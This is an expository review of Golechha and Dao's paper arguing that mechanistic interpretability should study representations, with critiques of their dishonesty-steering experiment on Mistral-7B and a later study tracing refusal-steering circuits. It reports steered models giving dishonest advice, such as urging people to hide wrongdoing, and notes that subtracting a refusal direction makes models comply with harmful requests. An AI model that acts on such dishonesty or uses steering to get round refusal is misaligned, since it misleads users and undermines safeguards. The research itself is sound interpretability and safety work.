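# Golechha and Dao's case for studying representations in mechanistic interpretability

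## What do Golechha and Dao argue about circuits and representations?

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal computations. *Challenges in Mechanistically Interpreting Model Representations* (2024) is a short paper by Satvik Golechha of Microsoft Research India and James Dao, an independent researcher in Australia. They argue that most work in the field has explained simple tasks in which a single predictable word shows whether the model succeeded, whereas behaviours such as dishonesty may show only over a whole answer. They therefore want researchers to study representations, the patterns of internal activations that encode something such as a topic or a tendency to lie. They support the proposal with a small experiment on dishonesty in one 7-billion-parameter language model.

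Golechha and Dao began the work during the training phase of MATS, a programme that prepares people for AI safety research, and released it in February 2024 as a position paper titled "Toward New Frameworks for Studying Model Representations". In July 2024 they revised and retitled it for a workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Vienna. In the revised abstract they put new emphasis on safety and trust, writing that most capabilities that matter for these are not trivial. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024*, an organiser described the event as the first academic workshop on the subject. It accepted 93 papers after double-blind review and was non-archival, so a paper there could still go to a journal or a main conference. The audience already knew Golechha and Dao's complaint, as the organisers had invited position pieces on the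 workshop's ICML page and mentioned there the criticism that the field concentrates on "cherry-picked, toy tasks".

### Circuits in a transformer

The argument depends on how a transformer, the standard design for language models, works. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position it holds a running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. A layer contains two kinds of component: attention heads, which move information between positions, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform information at one position. Within a head, the QK circuit determines which positions the head reads, and the OV circuit determines what it copies from them. After the last layer, a linear map called the unembedding turns the residual stream into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit makes the model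 more likely to produce that token next. The model appends the chosen token to the text and runs again, so it produces a long answer one token at a time.

A circuit is a subset of these components and connections that carries out a particular task. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced the best-known one in GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. A simple procedure can do this by finding the names, discarding any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues found heads that match each step. Some detect that "John" has already appeared. Others use that signal to keep the final heads, called "name movers", from attending to "John". The name movers then copy the remaining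 name to the output. The full circuit has 26 heads.

Wang and colleagues made all their prompts from 15 templates, filled with names one token long, so they could measure the result as the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 prompts this difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name scored higher 99.3% of the time. To find out which heads mattered, they replaced the names in each sentence with three unrelated ones, ran the model on that version too, and copied a head's activations from the second run into the first. If the logit difference then fell sharply, the head had been contributing to the right answer. This is a variant of activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another to see how much of the first run's behaviour it restores.

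Even this account has gaps. When Wang and colleagues disabled the name movers, backup heads performed the same function. Two heads made the right answer less likely, and the researchers could only guess why. The circuit also failed the most demanding of their tests.

### Representation engineering

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) liken circuit research to a view in neuroscience that cognition results from connections between individual neurons. They propose following the rival view, which starts from patterns of activity across whole populations of neurons.

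To find such a pattern for honesty, a researcher puts each of a set of instructions and their answers into two prompts, one that calls for honesty and a reference prompt that does not. The researcher records the model's activations at every token of the answer under both prompts and subtracts one set from the other. The first principal component of the differences, roughly the line along which they vary most, is used as the direction for honesty, a vector in activation space that represents the behaviour. Between 5 and 128 examples are usually enough.

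Zou and colleagues use such directions for reading and control. In reading, they take the dot product of an activation with the direction and treat the result as a score for the behaviour. In control, they change the activations, for instance by adding the direction while the model runs, which is known as steering. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey of the work that followed, keeps this division. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, Zou and colleagues improved on the model's ordinary accuracy by 18.1 percentage points. They also found directions for honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, behaviours for which no one had found a circuit.

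### From one token to a whole answer

Golechha and Dao begin with three tasks that circuit research had explained by 2024: identifying an indirect object, continuing a repeated sequence, and deciding whether one number is greater than another. They argue that these tasks are so simple that nobody needs deep learning to solve them. The tasks are also token-aligned, meaning that the prompts share a fixed structure and one predictable output token shows the result. They grant that this is convenient, because a researcher can judge the model by the first token it generates, average over many prompts, and build pairs of runs that differ in only one respect.

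Honesty does not fit this pattern, which Golechha and Dao illustrate with a chat about cheating. A user admits to cheating on an exam and asks whether to confess. The model's answer begins "Yes, you should confess", but then advises the user to confess that they got the result by hard work. A measure based on the first token, "Yes", counts the answer as honest. The dishonest part comes a dozen words later, and in another answer it might come elsewhere or be worded differently, so the researcher has no fixed position to measure.

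Golechha and Dao argue that forcing honesty into a token-aligned form, with prompts that allow only "yes" or "no", narrows the range of cases and can change the behaviour itself, from honesty to "honesty in a specific context". For example, a circuit for one-word replies about exams might explain little about how the same model misleads someone over several paragraphs.

Golechha and Dao argue that studying whole answers instead is impractical because there are too many possible ones. A vocabulary of *V* tokens allows $V^N$ different outputs of *N* tokens. The model they use has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which allows $32{,}000^{50}$, or about $10^{225}$, different answers of 50 tokens. Even five tokens allow more than $10^{22}$. Because nobody can examine the logits for all of these, Golechha and Dao conclude that "representations form just the right level of abstraction to study". If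 one direction in the residual stream accounts for dishonesty in many different answers, a researcher can study that direction without examining every answer.

### Features, behaviours and directions

Golechha and Dao make their proposal precise by defining two kinds of property. A feature is a property of the input, defined as a function $f:\mathbb{R}^n\to\{0,1\}$ that takes an input written as *n* numbers and returns 1 if the property is present. A behaviour is a property of a whole generated text, defined as a function from strings to $\{0,1\}$. Their examples of behaviours include truthfulness, toxicity and answering in the persona of a famous figure. They treat a model as a map from features to behaviours, with its representations linking the two.

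Golechha and Dao admit that their definitions are loose. If any function of the input counts as a feature, then everything is a feature, and restricting features to "human-interpretable" functions leaves the problem of defining that phrase. They suggest that information theory might supply a better definition, but don't work one out. They are not alone in lacking a precise definition. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a broad review of the field, still counts the nature of features among the field's most significant open questions. Defining behaviours in yes-or-no terms creates another problem, because someone has to decide whether a half-true answer counts as a yes or a no.

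A formula connects these properties to the inside of the model. Golechha and Dao write the activation $A_i$ of a layer or component *i* as a weighted sum of directions:

$$A_i=\sum_{b\in B}u_b^i\,b$$

Here *B* is a set of directions, each standing for a feature or behaviour, and the weight $u_b^i$ is the amount of direction *b* in the activation. The set may be over-complete, meaning it has more directions than the space has dimensions. Many researchers expect this of real models. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network can represent more features than it has dimensions if each feature is rarely active.

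Over-completeness has an awkward consequence, which a plane with three directions is enough to show. Let $b_1=(1,0)$, $b_2=(0,1)$ and $b_3=(1,1)$, suppose that $b_3$ stands for dishonesty, and suppose that a researcher observes the activation $(2,1)$. This equals $2b_1+b_2$, with no dishonesty in it. It also equals $b_1+b_3$, with a dishonesty weight of 1, and $2b_3-b_2$, with a weight of 2. In fact

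$$(2,1)=(2-t)\,b_1+(1-t)\,b_2+t\,b_3$$

for every number *t*. The activation and the list of directions together leave the amount of dishonesty entirely open.

A researcher needs a further rule to pick one answer, and the usual rule is sparsity, which means preferring the description with fewer directions or smaller weights. In the example, each of the three sums uses two directions, so counting directions doesn't separate them. Adding up the sizes of the weights does, since $b_1+b_3$ has a total of 2 and the other two have 3. Sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that learn to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions, build in a similar preference. But the preference is an assumption about the model, and Sharkey and colleagues doubt that sparser descriptions are always easier to interpret. The dot product that Zou and colleagues use for reading avoids the choice, but it can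 be the same for activations whose simplest descriptions differ. Both $(2,1)$ and $(3,0)$ have a dot product of 3 with $b_3$, although the simplest description of $(3,0)$ is $3b_1$, which includes no dishonesty.

Golechha and Dao acknowledge the problem that over-complete sets allow "exponentially many combinations", but reply that a researcher can interpret some of them, using the task at hand as a guide. That may be enough to find one useful direction, but it doesn't much help someone who wants the formula to give the contents of an activation.

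The formula also assumes that behaviours correspond to directions. Golechha and Dao's reason is that a model expresses a behaviour by choosing tokens, and the unembedding that scores the tokens is linear. They argue that however tangled a behaviour is in the early layers, it has to become a sum of linear contributions before it can affect the logits predictably. This argument is sound for the last step of the computation, setting aside the rescaling just before it. But it does not show that a single direction in a middle layer represents dishonesty in every context, because many nonlinear MLPs lie between that layer and the output. They also cite evidence from 2024 that language models represent some features nonlinearly.

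### How well the argument fits the field

Circuit research included the study of representations from the start. In *Zoom In*, the essay that set out the programme, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) called features "the fundamental unit of neural networks" and identified them with directions, meaning linear combinations of the neurons in a layer. They defined a circuit as a set of features and the weights that connect them. In one of their main examples, from the image model InceptionV1, neurons that respond to curves at a particular angle take input from simpler detectors of curves and lines in earlier layers. They worked out what the neurons represented and how the weights computed it in the same investigation.

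Wang and colleagues departed from this by taking whole attention heads as the parts of their circuit, and they say that their definition is coarser than the one in *Zoom In*. The complaint that researchers have studied the wrong unit therefore applies much better to circuit studies like theirs, which were prominent in 2022 and 2023, than to mechanistic interpretability in general. How far it applies beyond those studies depends partly on how "mechanistic interpretability" is defined. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish four uses of the term. The broad technical use covers any research on a model's internals, so the studies of truthfulness and sentiment directions that Golechha and Dao cite already belong to the field. The narrow technical use covers only causal explanations, which excludes descriptions of how a model arranges its representations. Golechha and Dao's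 claim that representations are under-studied is more plausible if they mean that few people had given causal accounts of them.

Golechha and Dao's argument also has a gap, because whether to study heads or directions is a separate choice from whether to use one-token tasks or long answers. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) studies sparse features, the kind of unit Golechha and Dao recommend, but it still uses the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. It gives the usual reasons: the right answer is a single token, which makes success easy to score, and the template varies in controlled ways. A researcher could also, in principle, patch heads and score the effect over many tokens of a long answer. Golechha and Dao have good reasons for leaving token-aligned tasks behind, but those reasons do not by themselves favour representations over components.

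The number of possible outputs is a weaker argument than it seems, because the error of an estimate from a random sample depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the population. If a researcher draws 1,000 answers at random from a model and judges each one, the standard error on the share of dishonest answers is at most 1.6 percentage points, whether the model could have produced a million different answers or $10^{225}$. But sampling can miss rare behaviour. A lie that turns up once in 100,000 answers will most likely not appear among 1,000 of them, and such cases can be the important ones for safety.

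Studying representations does not reduce the number of cases either. Each of the $10^{225}$ possible answers has its own activations, so there are at least as many activation patterns to examine as answers. Researchers hope that one direction works the same way across nearly all of them, which would make it unnecessary to examine each one, but they can test this only on a sample. Zou and colleagues also compute their directions from a sample of texts. The case for representations here, if there is one, is that they may generalise better than a circuit found on 15 templates, which experiments would have to test.

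### What representation engineering leaves open

Golechha and Dao take their method for finding directions from Zou and colleagues, and they credit it with handling far more complicated behaviours than circuit analysis had. But they object that the method fails to answer "how a model works" and yields no concrete, verifiable interpretation. If adding a vector at one layer makes a model lie, the researcher knows that the vector has an effect, but not which heads and MLPs respond to it, how the change goes on to affect the model's choice of words, or why training produced that direction. Golechha and Dao want to study the same representations as Zou and colleagues, but ask the questions about them that circuit researchers ask about circuits.

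Zou and colleagues would accept only part of this. They think small mechanisms are a poor way to explain complex systems, much as neurotransmitters would be a poor way to study psychology, and that representations deserve study at their own level. They also point to networks that keep working after researchers remove entire layers, which they consider incompatible with a purely circuit-based account. But they write that a good reading score is evidence of correlation, not an explanation. To show that a direction is a cause, a researcher has to manipulate it and see the output change. To show that it is necessary, the researcher has to remove it and see the behaviour weaken, and to show that it is sufficient, put it back and see the behaviour return. Most of their own experiments test correlation or the effects of manipulation.

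*Activation space interpretability may be doomed* illustrates a more basic worry about starting from activations. In its example, a model receives two numbers, *x* and *y*, and treats them as unrelated, but every pair in the data happens to lie on a complicated curve. Someone who plots the model's activations will find the curve and may think the model has learned it, even though no part of the computation uses it. A direction for dishonesty could likewise be only a regularity in the texts that the researcher fed in. Steering is some protection, since a vector that reliably changes the answers must affect the computation, but it does not establish that the model relies on that vector when it lies without being steered.

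## What did their experiment on dishonesty find, and how much does it show?

Golechha and Dao ran their experiment on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, a chat model with 32 layers. They computed a direction meant to make the model dishonest, added it to the model's activations, and used the standard tools of circuit research to study how it changed the answers. They report that adding the direction made the model dishonest, but that they learned little from the tools about why.

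### Making the direction

Golechha and Dao followed the method of Zou and colleagues, which compares two prompts. One begins "Pretend you're an honest person making statements about the world", and the other asks for a dishonest person. Both continue with the start of the same true statement. The researcher cuts the statement after the first token, then after the second, and so on, recording the residual stream at the last token each time. Because the two prompts are otherwise the same, subtracting one activation from the other removes most of the information about the statement itself.

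The direction is the first principal component of these differences. Principal component analysis subtracts the average before measuring variation. If every difference pointed from dishonest to honest, the analysis would subtract the direction the researcher is looking for, so Zou and colleagues reverse the sign of every other difference.

Golechha and Dao did this separately for each layer, which gave them 32 vectors for honesty. The opposite of each vector is the dishonesty direction for that layer. Neighbouring layers have similar directions, and the directions in the last ten layers are all very similar to one another.

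They then added the layer 15 direction at every token position while the model answered 20 questions. In one, a user has taken credit for a colleague's work and asks whether to admit it to the boss. The model's normal answer is yes. With the direction added, its answer is no, followed by advice never to admit to lying or stealing ideas. Golechha and Dao report that adding the direction made the model dishonest on all 20 questions. ChatGPT wrote the questions in response to a single request, and most are about whether to own up to something or report it, so they are not a random sample. If they were, 20 successes out of 20 would put the true success rate above 86% with 95% confidence.

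Golechha and Dao also computed a direction for truthfulness in a different model, Llama-2-7B-chat, using a method from Marks and Tegmark (2023). The direction separated true statements from false ones with 95.05% accuracy. This result has little bearing on the dishonesty results, and high accuracy doesn't show that a direction affects what a model does. Zou and colleagues compared several ways of finding a direction for how pleasant a scenario is. The direction they found with logistic regression classified scenarios best but had almost no effect when they used it to steer the model.

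### Are the steered answers dishonest?

Golechha and Dao define dishonesty as output that is inconsistent with the model's internal belief. Most of the 20 answers don't clearly meet this definition. Sixteen begin with "No", and most of those advise the user not to admit, report or tell something. A model could give this kind of dishonest advice without contradicting any belief of its own. The clearest falsehood among the openings is the claim that Paris is not the capital of France.

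The model's normal answers are some evidence that it "believes" people should own up. But the injection might have changed that belief, or the character the model was playing, and not just what it was willing to say. A vector for secrecy or for bad advice in general would produce many of the same answers. So would one that favours "no", since the honest answer to most of these questions is "yes". Asking questions whose honest answer is "no", such as whether to hide a mistake from the boss, would help to distinguish these explanations.

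Some evidence also suggests that honesty directions respond to the topic of lying as well as the act. Zou and colleagues built a lie detector from their honesty direction and tested it on a model playing a student with a bad grade. The detector responded to the words "say that I did better", although the model was explaining why it would not do that.

Golechha and Dao report no comparison with a random vector of the same length, which would show how much of the effect comes from simply disturbing the model. A steering study on programming languages, summarised by the Bau Lab, includes such a comparison. A random vector probably would not make 16 of 20 answers begin with "No", as the dishonesty direction did. But that would show only that the direction has a specific effect, which might be something other than dishonesty.

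Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023), in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, better distinguished dishonesty from ignorance. They gave LLaMA-2-70b-chat true-or-false statements so easy that a much smaller model could judge them confidently. With the best prompts, the large model was right over 95% of the time when told to be honest, and often less than 5% of the time when told to lie. Guessing would give about 50%, so the model must have used the right answer to avoid it so reliably.

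More recent steering research uses MASK, a benchmark that separates honesty from knowledge. Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025) found that spreading steering over many layers improved honesty in six of seven models, compared with both no steering and single-layer steering. In *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering*, a single honesty direction raised the MASK score of Llama-3.3-70B from 53.6% to 81.2%. Both studies steer models towards honesty, so they don't confirm the Mistral result. They do make it more plausible that such directions affect honesty itself, not just yes-or-no advice.

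### Does the direction just promote dishonest words?

Golechha and Dao first tested the explanation that the vector raises the scores of generally dishonest words, which then draw the model into dishonest answers. They applied the unembedding to the layer 15 direction alone and converted the resulting scores to probabilities. The top token was "fake", with a probability of 0.0073, followed by "secret" with 0.0069. The rest of the top ten were "ango", "rub", "Fine", "convenient", "perfectly", "completely", "exagger" and "Rub". They considered these tokens seemingly arbitrary and the distribution fairly flat, so they rejected the explanation.

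The tokens don't look entirely arbitrary, though, since "fake", "secret" and "exagger" (the start of "exaggerate") are obviously connected with dishonesty. The probabilities also look less small when compared with chance, which Golechha and Dao don't do. A uniform distribution over the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary would give each one about 0.00003, and "fake" has more than 200 times that.

The flatness of the distribution is weak evidence too, because the same direction can give a flat or a sharply peaked distribution depending on the vector's length. Doubling a vector doubles all its scores, which makes the probabilities more uneven. At the vector's original length, "fake" is about 3.3 times as likely as "Rub", the tenth token. If the vector were 8.25 times as long, which is the largest injection strength in one of Golechha and Dao's later tests, "fake" would be over 20,000 times as likely.

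Golechha and Dao also unembedded the directions of the other layers. Around layers 16 to 21, the top tokens include "myth", "fake", "nonsense" and "false", and they acknowledge that a few such tokens are related to dishonesty. In the last ten layers, the top tokens are mostly words like "sky", "moon", "grass" and "birds", which looks stranger. Theia Vogel's blog post about the same model, *Representation Engineering Mistral-7B an Acid Trip*, suggests where these words might come from. Vogel made an honesty vector from almost the same prompts and subtracted it while the model generated an excuse for being late for work. The excuse was that the sky was green, that the model had gone out on the moon, and that it had a secret weapon in its pocket. Subtracting less of the vector produced a believable lie, that a party had been a work event.

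So "sky", "moon" and "secret" may be words this model uses when it plays a person who makes false statements about the world, as the prompts asked. The late directions would then partly reflect the prompts. This also fits the worry that the vector represents a character who says absurd things more than it represents concealing a belief.

Golechha and Dao's conclusion could still be right. The top ten tokens add up to only 3.8% of the probability, and they don't include "No", the first word of most of the steered answers. A direct push towards words like "fake" also doesn't explain why the model produces advice to keep quiet about a broken window. The test is some evidence that later layers do more than pass the vector on to the output, but it doesn't rule out that promoting certain words is part of the effect.

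### Does the injection have to continue?

Another possibility is that the injection only changes the first word from "Yes" to "No", and the rest of the answer follows from that word. To test this, Golechha and Dao compared the log probability of each token in the steered answers with and without the injection. If only the first word mattered, the two log probabilities should differ at that word and be close afterwards.

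Golechha and Dao write in the main text that the model needs the injection "all along" the answer, but in the figure caption they write that only a fraction of the positions need it. The caption seems more accurate, because they mark only some tokens as having a large difference. Many of the others are easy to predict from the words before them, such as "not" after "No, you should". Both descriptions count against the idea that the first word is enough, but they suggest different things about how steering works. An injection that matters at only a few choices in an answer might act through something much more specific than one that is needed at every word.

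The comparison also can't show what the model would do if the injection stopped. After "No, you should not report it to the police", the steered model calls reporting a common myth. The unsteered model might assign that exact phrase a low probability and still give some other bad reason. Its answer would then be just as dishonest, even though the log probabilities differed a lot. The same difficulty with single tokens led Golechha and Dao to study representations. A more direct test would be to inject the vector for only the first few tokens, let the model finish, and judge the whole answer.

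### Which components produce the effect?

Golechha and Dao first used direct logit attribution to find the parts of the model that respond to the vector. Because the unembedding is linear, a token's score is a sum with one term for each attention head and MLP, ignoring the final rescaling. They computed these terms at twelve injection strengths. Components before layer 15 were necessarily unaffected. After it, many components contributed more to the dishonest tokens, and the largest contributions came from MLPs. On several prompts, the MLP in layer 30 favoured honesty instead.

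From this they conclude that injections "do not affect sparse circuits", and that patching is therefore harder and less useful for understanding representations. The figure shows a single prompt, although they write that most of the components were the same on several others. A more serious problem is that direct logit attribution measures only each component's direct effect on the output. Suppose one head in layer 16 reads the injected vector and writes a signal that 20 later MLPs respond to. The method would show 20 contributions spread over many layers, even though all of them depend on that one head.

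Dao and three co-authors had already documented another weakness of the method in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023). They studied a small four-layer transformer and found that six of the eight heads in the third layer remove most of what one head in the first layer has written, about 90.7% of it in the median case. Direct logit attribution credits the first-layer head for its output without accounting for the later removal.

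Janiak and colleagues showed how misleading direct logit attribution can be with the sentence "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom". The method indicates that the first-layer head favours "bottom" over "top". But when they replaced the head's input with unrelated text 300 times, its score hardly changed, so the head could not have been using the sentence to choose the word. When they did the same to four other heads with high scores, the scores changed a great deal, as expected.

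In Mistral, the MLP in layer 30, the second-to-last layer, could similarly be making its opposite contribution by removing part of what earlier components wrote. That is only a guess, since Janiak and colleagues studied one head in one small model. They recommend testing varied prompts and using activation patching alongside direct logit attribution, and Golechha and Dao later used patching.

They also give a reason why the response of the MLPs is hard to analyse. If an attention head keeps reading the same positions, adding a vector *d* to the residual stream changes its output by a fixed amount, $W_{OV}d$, where $W_{OV}$ is the matrix of the head's OV circuit. An MLP in Mistral computes

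$$y=W_{out}\big(W_{in}r * \mathrm{SiLU}(W_{gate}r)\big)$$

where *r* is the residual stream, $*$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and $\mathrm{SiLU}(x)=x/(1+e^{-x})$. Here the effect of *d* depends on what else is in the stream. In a one-dimensional version with all weights equal to 1, adding 1 to the input raises the output by 0.73 if the input was 0, and by 5.05 if it was 2. The same injection can therefore have quite different effects on different prompts. Golechha and Dao also compared each component's output with the dishonesty directions of later layers, and found that attention layers tend to push slightly against those directions.

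### Patching single components and pairs

In activation patching, the "clean" run is usually the ordinary one. Golechha and Dao reverse this. Their clean run is the one with the injection, in which the model is dishonest, and their "corrupted" run is the same prompt without it. They copy one component's activation from the injected run into the ordinary one and measure how much of the dishonest behaviour returns:

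$$\text{Recovery}=1-\frac{D_{KL}(p_{\text{clean}}\,\|\,p_{\text{patched}})}{D_{KL}(p_{\text{clean}}\,\|\,p_{\text{corrupted}})}$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{KL}$, measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when they are the same. Recovery is therefore 1 if the patch reproduces the injected run's probabilities, 0 if it leaves the model as far from them as before, and negative if it moves the model further away.

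For example, suppose the only possible tokens are "No" and "Yes". "No" has a probability of 0.9 in the injected run and 0.1 in the ordinary run, and a patch raises it from 0.1 to 0.3. The two divergences are then 0.79 and 1.76, so recovery is 1 − 0.79/1.76, or about 0.55. Recovery is over a half even though the patch moved the probability only a quarter of the way, so a recovery figure can't be read as the share of the behaviour that a component explains.

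Patching single heads had little effect. In one figure, Golechha and Dao describe many heads as each making a small contribution. In another, which averages over the 20 prompts, they describe very few heads as consistently important. Both can be true if different heads matter on different prompts. But in that case, the average gives little evidence about whether a small group of heads accounts for most of the behavior on any one prompt, as a sparse circuit would require.

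The experiment's design also tends to make single patches look weak. The injected vector enters the residual stream at layer 15, where every later component can read it. Copying one head's output into the ordinary run restores that head's response but not the vector, so the components after it still behave almost normally. If the head's output matters only in combination with the outputs of those later components, patching it alone won't reveal its importance.

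Golechha and Dao also patched pairs of components, because patching one at a time can miss components that work together or do the same job. To save computation, they patched whole attention layers and MLPs instead of single heads. Patching a pair often had a larger effect than the two single patches added together. Layer 16 stood out in combination with many others, though it had not in the single patches. It comes right after the injection, so it may do early processing that later layers depend on.

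Part of this result may come from the measure, however, a possibility Golechha and Dao don't discuss. They patched in both directions, from the injected run into the ordinary one and from the ordinary run into the injected one, and for the second direction they report 1 minus recovery. In the example above, a patch from the ordinary run that lowers the probability of "No" from 0.90 to 0.85 scores 0.007. Two patches that each change the logits by that amount together lower it to 0.77 and score 0.033, more than four times as much, although they don't interact. The KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change, so larger-than-additive effects are expected in this direction.

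In the other direction, the measure makes larger-than-additive recovery harder to find. Two patches that would each score 0.55 alone in the example score 0.89 together, well short of double. Such recovery is therefore better evidence that components really do combine, though with a full vocabulary it could also arise if each patch cancels unwanted side effects of the other.

### Does this rule out a sparse circuit?

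Campbell and colleagues got a very different result by patching many heads at once. They copied activations from a run in which LLaMA-2-70b-chat was told to be honest into one in which it was told to lie. Patching all the heads in layers 19 to 23 made most of the answers correct. They then left out one head at a time and found that only 46 mattered, or 0.9% of the heads in the model. Patching just these 46 raised accuracy on scientific facts from 4.4% to 83%, which was higher than with all the heads in the five layers.

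They chose the heads using 50 statements and one pair of prompts, and the same heads worked for most other topics and prompts they tried. But for one pair of prompts, accuracy on statements about inventions and chemical elements stayed below 50%.

This doesn't refute Golechha and Dao, because Campbell and colleagues used a larger model and made it lie with an instruction instead of a vector. Their task was also token-aligned, since they started each answer for the model so that the next word would be "True" or "False". The circuit for choosing that word could be much smaller than whatever produces a misleading paragraph. But their study shows that a small set of heads can control a form of dishonesty, and that a search can find such a set by patching many heads together and then removing them one by one. Golechha and Dao's tests stopped at pairs of layers. The 16 layers after the injection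 contain 512 heads, which form 130,816 pairs and far too many larger groups to test them all, but a search like Campbell and colleagues' doesn't require testing every group.

Golechha and Dao conclude that their results leave two questions open: how and why representations form, and how they affect a long answer. They take this as a reason to develop new frameworks. They did not examine training in any of their tests, so they could not have shown much about why the direction formed, however good their tools were. On the second question, they showed that they could not find a clear mechanism using several standard methods in a fairly simple way. This does not show that the methods can't find one, or that the mechanism is spread across the whole model.

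## Can circuit methods trace how a steering direction works?

Golechha and Dao patched one or two components at a time and found no clear mechanism behind their dishonesty direction. Two years later, in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) studied a direction for refusing requests in three chat models, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. Adding the direction makes these models refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes them comply with harmful ones. Cheng and colleagues scored every connection through which the direction could act, and found that about a tenth of the connections were enough to reproduce most of its effect.

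### Patching at every token

Cheng and colleagues compare the same two runs as Golechha and Dao did, one with steering and one without, on the same prompt. Over a long answer this causes a problem. Once one run has started to refuse and the other to help, the two contain different text, and a researcher can't tell which differences in their activations come from the steering. Cheng and colleagues therefore give both runs the same answer to read. Their method has five steps:

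1. The steered model writes an answer, always choosing the most likely next token.
2. The researchers feed this answer, token by token, to the model with and without steering, and record which token each run would choose next.
3. They ignore positions where both runs choose the same token. At the others, they subtract the logit of the unsteered run's choice from the logit of the steered run's choice.
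4. For each connection between two components, they estimate how much this difference would rise in the unsteered run if that connection alone carried its steered value.
5. They average the estimates over all positions and answers.

Suppose the steered answer is "I cannot help with that". At the first position, the unsteered run might predict "Sure", so the position counts. After "I cannot", both runs might predict "help", so that position doesn't count. In Gemma, the predictions differed at 40,473 of 153,896 positions, about a quarter. This fits Golechha and Dao's remark that only a fraction of the positions in an answer need the injection. Cheng and colleagues also repeat the procedure with the unsteered model's answers as the shared text.

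Testing each connection with a separate run would be slow, since Qwen has 195,865 of them after the layer where steering starts. For a connection from component *u* to component *v*, Cheng and colleagues use an approximation:

$$\text{score}(u\to v)=(u-u^*)\cdot\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}\right|_{\text{strength } i/10}$$

Here $u$ and $u^*$ are the first component's outputs with and without steering, and *m* is the logit difference from step 3. The derivative measures how sensitive *m* is to the second component's input. A connection therefore scores highly if steering changes the first component's output and the choice of token depends on the second component's input. Because that sensitivity can change as steering gets stronger, they average the derivative over ten steering strengths.

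To build a circuit, they take the highest-scoring connections and drop any that don't lie on a path from the steering layer to the output. They then steer the model while holding every connection outside the circuit at its unsteered value. The share of the effect that survives is the circuit's faithfulness:

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(\text{circuit})-m(\text{no steering})}{m(\text{full steering})-m(\text{no steering})}$$

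For example, if full steering raises the logit difference from −2 to 4 and the circuit alone raises it to 3.1, faithfulness is 5.1/6, or 0.85. Cheng and colleagues use 0.85 as their threshold. This test keeps the injected vector in place, unlike Golechha and Dao's single patches.

| Model | Connections after steering starts | Connections needed for 0.85 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 8,790 | 900 | 10.2% |
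| Llama 3.2 3B | 124,441 | 13,500 | 10.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 195,865 | 16,100 | 8.2% |

The choice of connections matters a lot. In Gemma and Llama, random circuits twice as large had a faithfulness below 0.1. The connections left out of the circuits recovered almost nothing on their own.

Cheng and colleagues trained two more refusal vectors for Gemma and Llama, using different methods. The three vectors pointed in rather different directions, with cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42. But their circuits overlapped by about 90% or more, and each vector worked well through the circuits found for the others. This suggests that the circuits have more to do with refusal than with one particular vector. The three results are not fully independent, though, because the researchers used the first vector to generate some of the training answers for the other two and applied all three at the same layer.

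Multi-token patching follows only the answers that the model gives, so it doesn't have to consider the vast number of possible answers. But it still scores one choice of token at a time. If an answer turns dishonest only partway through, as in Golechha and Dao's exam example, an average over positions would include the dishonest words but not show that they are the ones that matter. Refusal is an easier case, because it usually appears early in an answer and in stock phrases such as "I cannot".

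### What attention heads do with the direction

Steering could change where an attention head reads, through its QK circuit, or what it copies, through its OV circuit. Cheng and colleagues tested both possibilities by holding one part at its unsteered values while the steered models generated whole answers. They then measured how often steering still produced the intended refusal or compliance.

Freezing the QK circuits reduced the steering effect by only 8.83% on average and 15% in the worst case, while freezing what the heads copy reduced it by 64%. So the heads attend to mostly the same positions as without steering, and the steering acts through what they copy.

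The small role of QK may come partly from steering at every position at once. A head's output is a weighted average of what it copies from different positions, with weights that add up to 1. If a researcher adds the same vector at every position, the average contains that vector, apart from some rescaling, whichever positions the head reads. QK could play a larger role if the researcher added the vector at only one position.

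Cheng and colleagues call what a head makes of the steering vector its "steering value vector":

$$\mathrm{svv}_h(s)=(s\odot\gamma)\,W_{OV}^h$$

Here *s* is the steering vector, $\gamma$ contains the fixed weights of the normalisation before the attention layer, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $W_{OV}^h$ is the matrix of head *h*'s OV circuit. The result doesn't depend on the prompt, so a researcher can compute it once for each head and apply the unembedding to see which tokens it promotes. Removing only this direct contribution reduced the steering effect by 47%, which is most of the reduction caused by freezing the OV circuits entirely.

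Some of these vectors are much easier to interpret than the direction they come from. One of the trained vectors for Gemma decodes to tokens such as "disambiguazione" and "httphttps". After it passes through head 1 in layer 16, at least 15 of the top 20 tokens relate to prohibition, prevention or safety. The evidence from other heads is less convincing. For head 7 in layer 17, Cheng and colleagues highlight "never", "ephemeral" and "malignant", but the full list also includes "ciudad", "riffe" and "seille". Someone who looks for tokens related to refusal in the top 20 from each of many heads will probably find some by chance.

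Golechha and Dao's term $W_{OV}d$ is nearly the same expression. They concluded that attention's direct effect was to push "arbitrary tokens". But the figure they cite shows tokens decoded from the dishonesty directions before any head has transformed them, so it can't show which tokens the heads' outputs would promote. Cheng and colleagues' results make it worth decoding those outputs for the dishonesty direction too. The outputs might still decode to arbitrary tokens, since refusal and dishonesty need not work alike.

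### Which components write the direction

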